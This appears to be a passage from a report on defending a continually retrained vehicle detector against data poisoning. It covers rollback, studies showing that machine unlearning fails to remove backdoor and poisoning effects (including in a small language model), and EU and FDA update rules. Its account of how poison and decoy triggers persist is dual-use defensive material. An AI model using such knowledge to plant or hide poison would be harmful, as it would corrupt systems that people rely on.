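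Training separate models can require only modest computing, because the operator trains just one new model a month and the models can share most of their structure. In the main experiment, they all used the same language model and differed only in a small final layer. Separate models also make rollback easier. If the poison is confined to March and April, the operator can remove those two months' models from the vote and keep what the others have learned since.

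### Removing poison after its discovery

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld explain in *Hard to Forget* that retraining a model from scratch without a piece of data completely removes that data's influence, but takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning tries to avoid that computation by adjusting the existing model until it behaves as if it had never learned from the data.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods against several kinds of data poisoning in an image classifier and a small language model. Each method had a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computing that the original training took, but none consistently matched full retraining.

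In one test, poison in 2.5% of the training images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the remaining clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. With two other methods, the model did no better than chance. But continued training typically failed against poison aimed at particular images, even when the model's overall accuracy was good. A standard test of whether a model had forgotten its data also made several methods look more successful than they were.

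Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to remove, which they tested on simpler models. Poison moves a model's weights much further than ordinary examples do, so reversing the change takes more steps than the computing limit allows. It also moves the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, so more training on clean data does not move them back. The image poison in these tests was made by changing pixels, and pictures of decoys may affect a model differently.

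An operator will rarely have a complete list of the decoys. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel and colleagues manipulated 1% of the training data and found that even full retraining failed when they removed only the known 80% of the manipulated data. However, Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that weakens the parts of the model most closely tied to the known poison, removed a simple backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified. In *Potion* (2024), Schoepf and Foster improved on this method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

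*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains that when all the bad examples share a pattern, such as a trigger, a model can relearn it from a handful left in the data. Random labelling mistakes share no pattern, so any left behind have little effect on other examples. Potion works well on triggers but fails on random mistakes. REM adds new capacity to the model, directs the effect of the bad data into it, and then removes or switches off that capacity. It did well on both kinds of error when between 10% and 100% of the bad data had been identified, but it was tested only on two collections of small images.

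*MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning methods, also found that the methods' success against poisoning varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. An operator who doesn't know exactly how the system was poisoned would therefore struggle to choose a method.

Inflatables that look alike and are all labelled "tank" are probably more like a backdoor trigger than like random labelling mistakes. If 300 of an operator's 500 "tank" images show decoys, and the operator finds and deletes 80% of the decoy images, the remaining 60 still make up 23% of the class. Tracing errors back to the training examples that caused them, which NIST calls poison forensics, may help the operator find more of the decoys. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, showed that removing data can also activate a hidden attack, so the operator should test a cleaned model as thoroughly as any other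 update.

An operator that already retrains on half a million images every month can probably retrain from scratch, so its main problem is finding the decoys. It would be safer to keep only images taken before the first known decoy, and later ones that somebody has independently confirmed, than to delete only the images known to be bad. But this would discard most of what the cameras have recorded since then, including genuine changes.

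### What the rules require

NIST's taxonomy is NIST's "voluntary guidance". It helps an operator choose defences and understand their limits, but nobody has to follow it.

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in service to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that selects and labels its own training images can create such a feedback loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that these loops can also make the data a model receives drift from its training data.

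Article 15 also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which could include rollback, as one possible way to make a system robust, but it sets no waiting period or test score. Physical poisoning fits the wording awkwardly because the article is about "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and parking a strange vehicle on a public road does not require the operator's authorisation.

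These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for systems built into regulated products as 2 August 2028. The European Union's amending regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring systems in service, three months before the first of these dates. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover an army's tank detector, but a civilian border-control system could count as high-risk.

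US rules for medical devices address the problem of slow updates more directly. A manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the manufacturer instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, then make the listed changes without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

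The December 2024 text of the guidance covers both manual updates and automatic continuous learning. The FDA asks manufacturers to set in advance the criteria for accepting an update. The test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that wants the faster route has to follow the plan the FDA authorised.

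The border operator could write a similar plan before its first update, with a waiting period, a limit on missed tanks and the conditions for rollback. It would also need a rule for emergencies, because a new vehicle that the detector cannot recognise may arrive long before the three-month wait ends.
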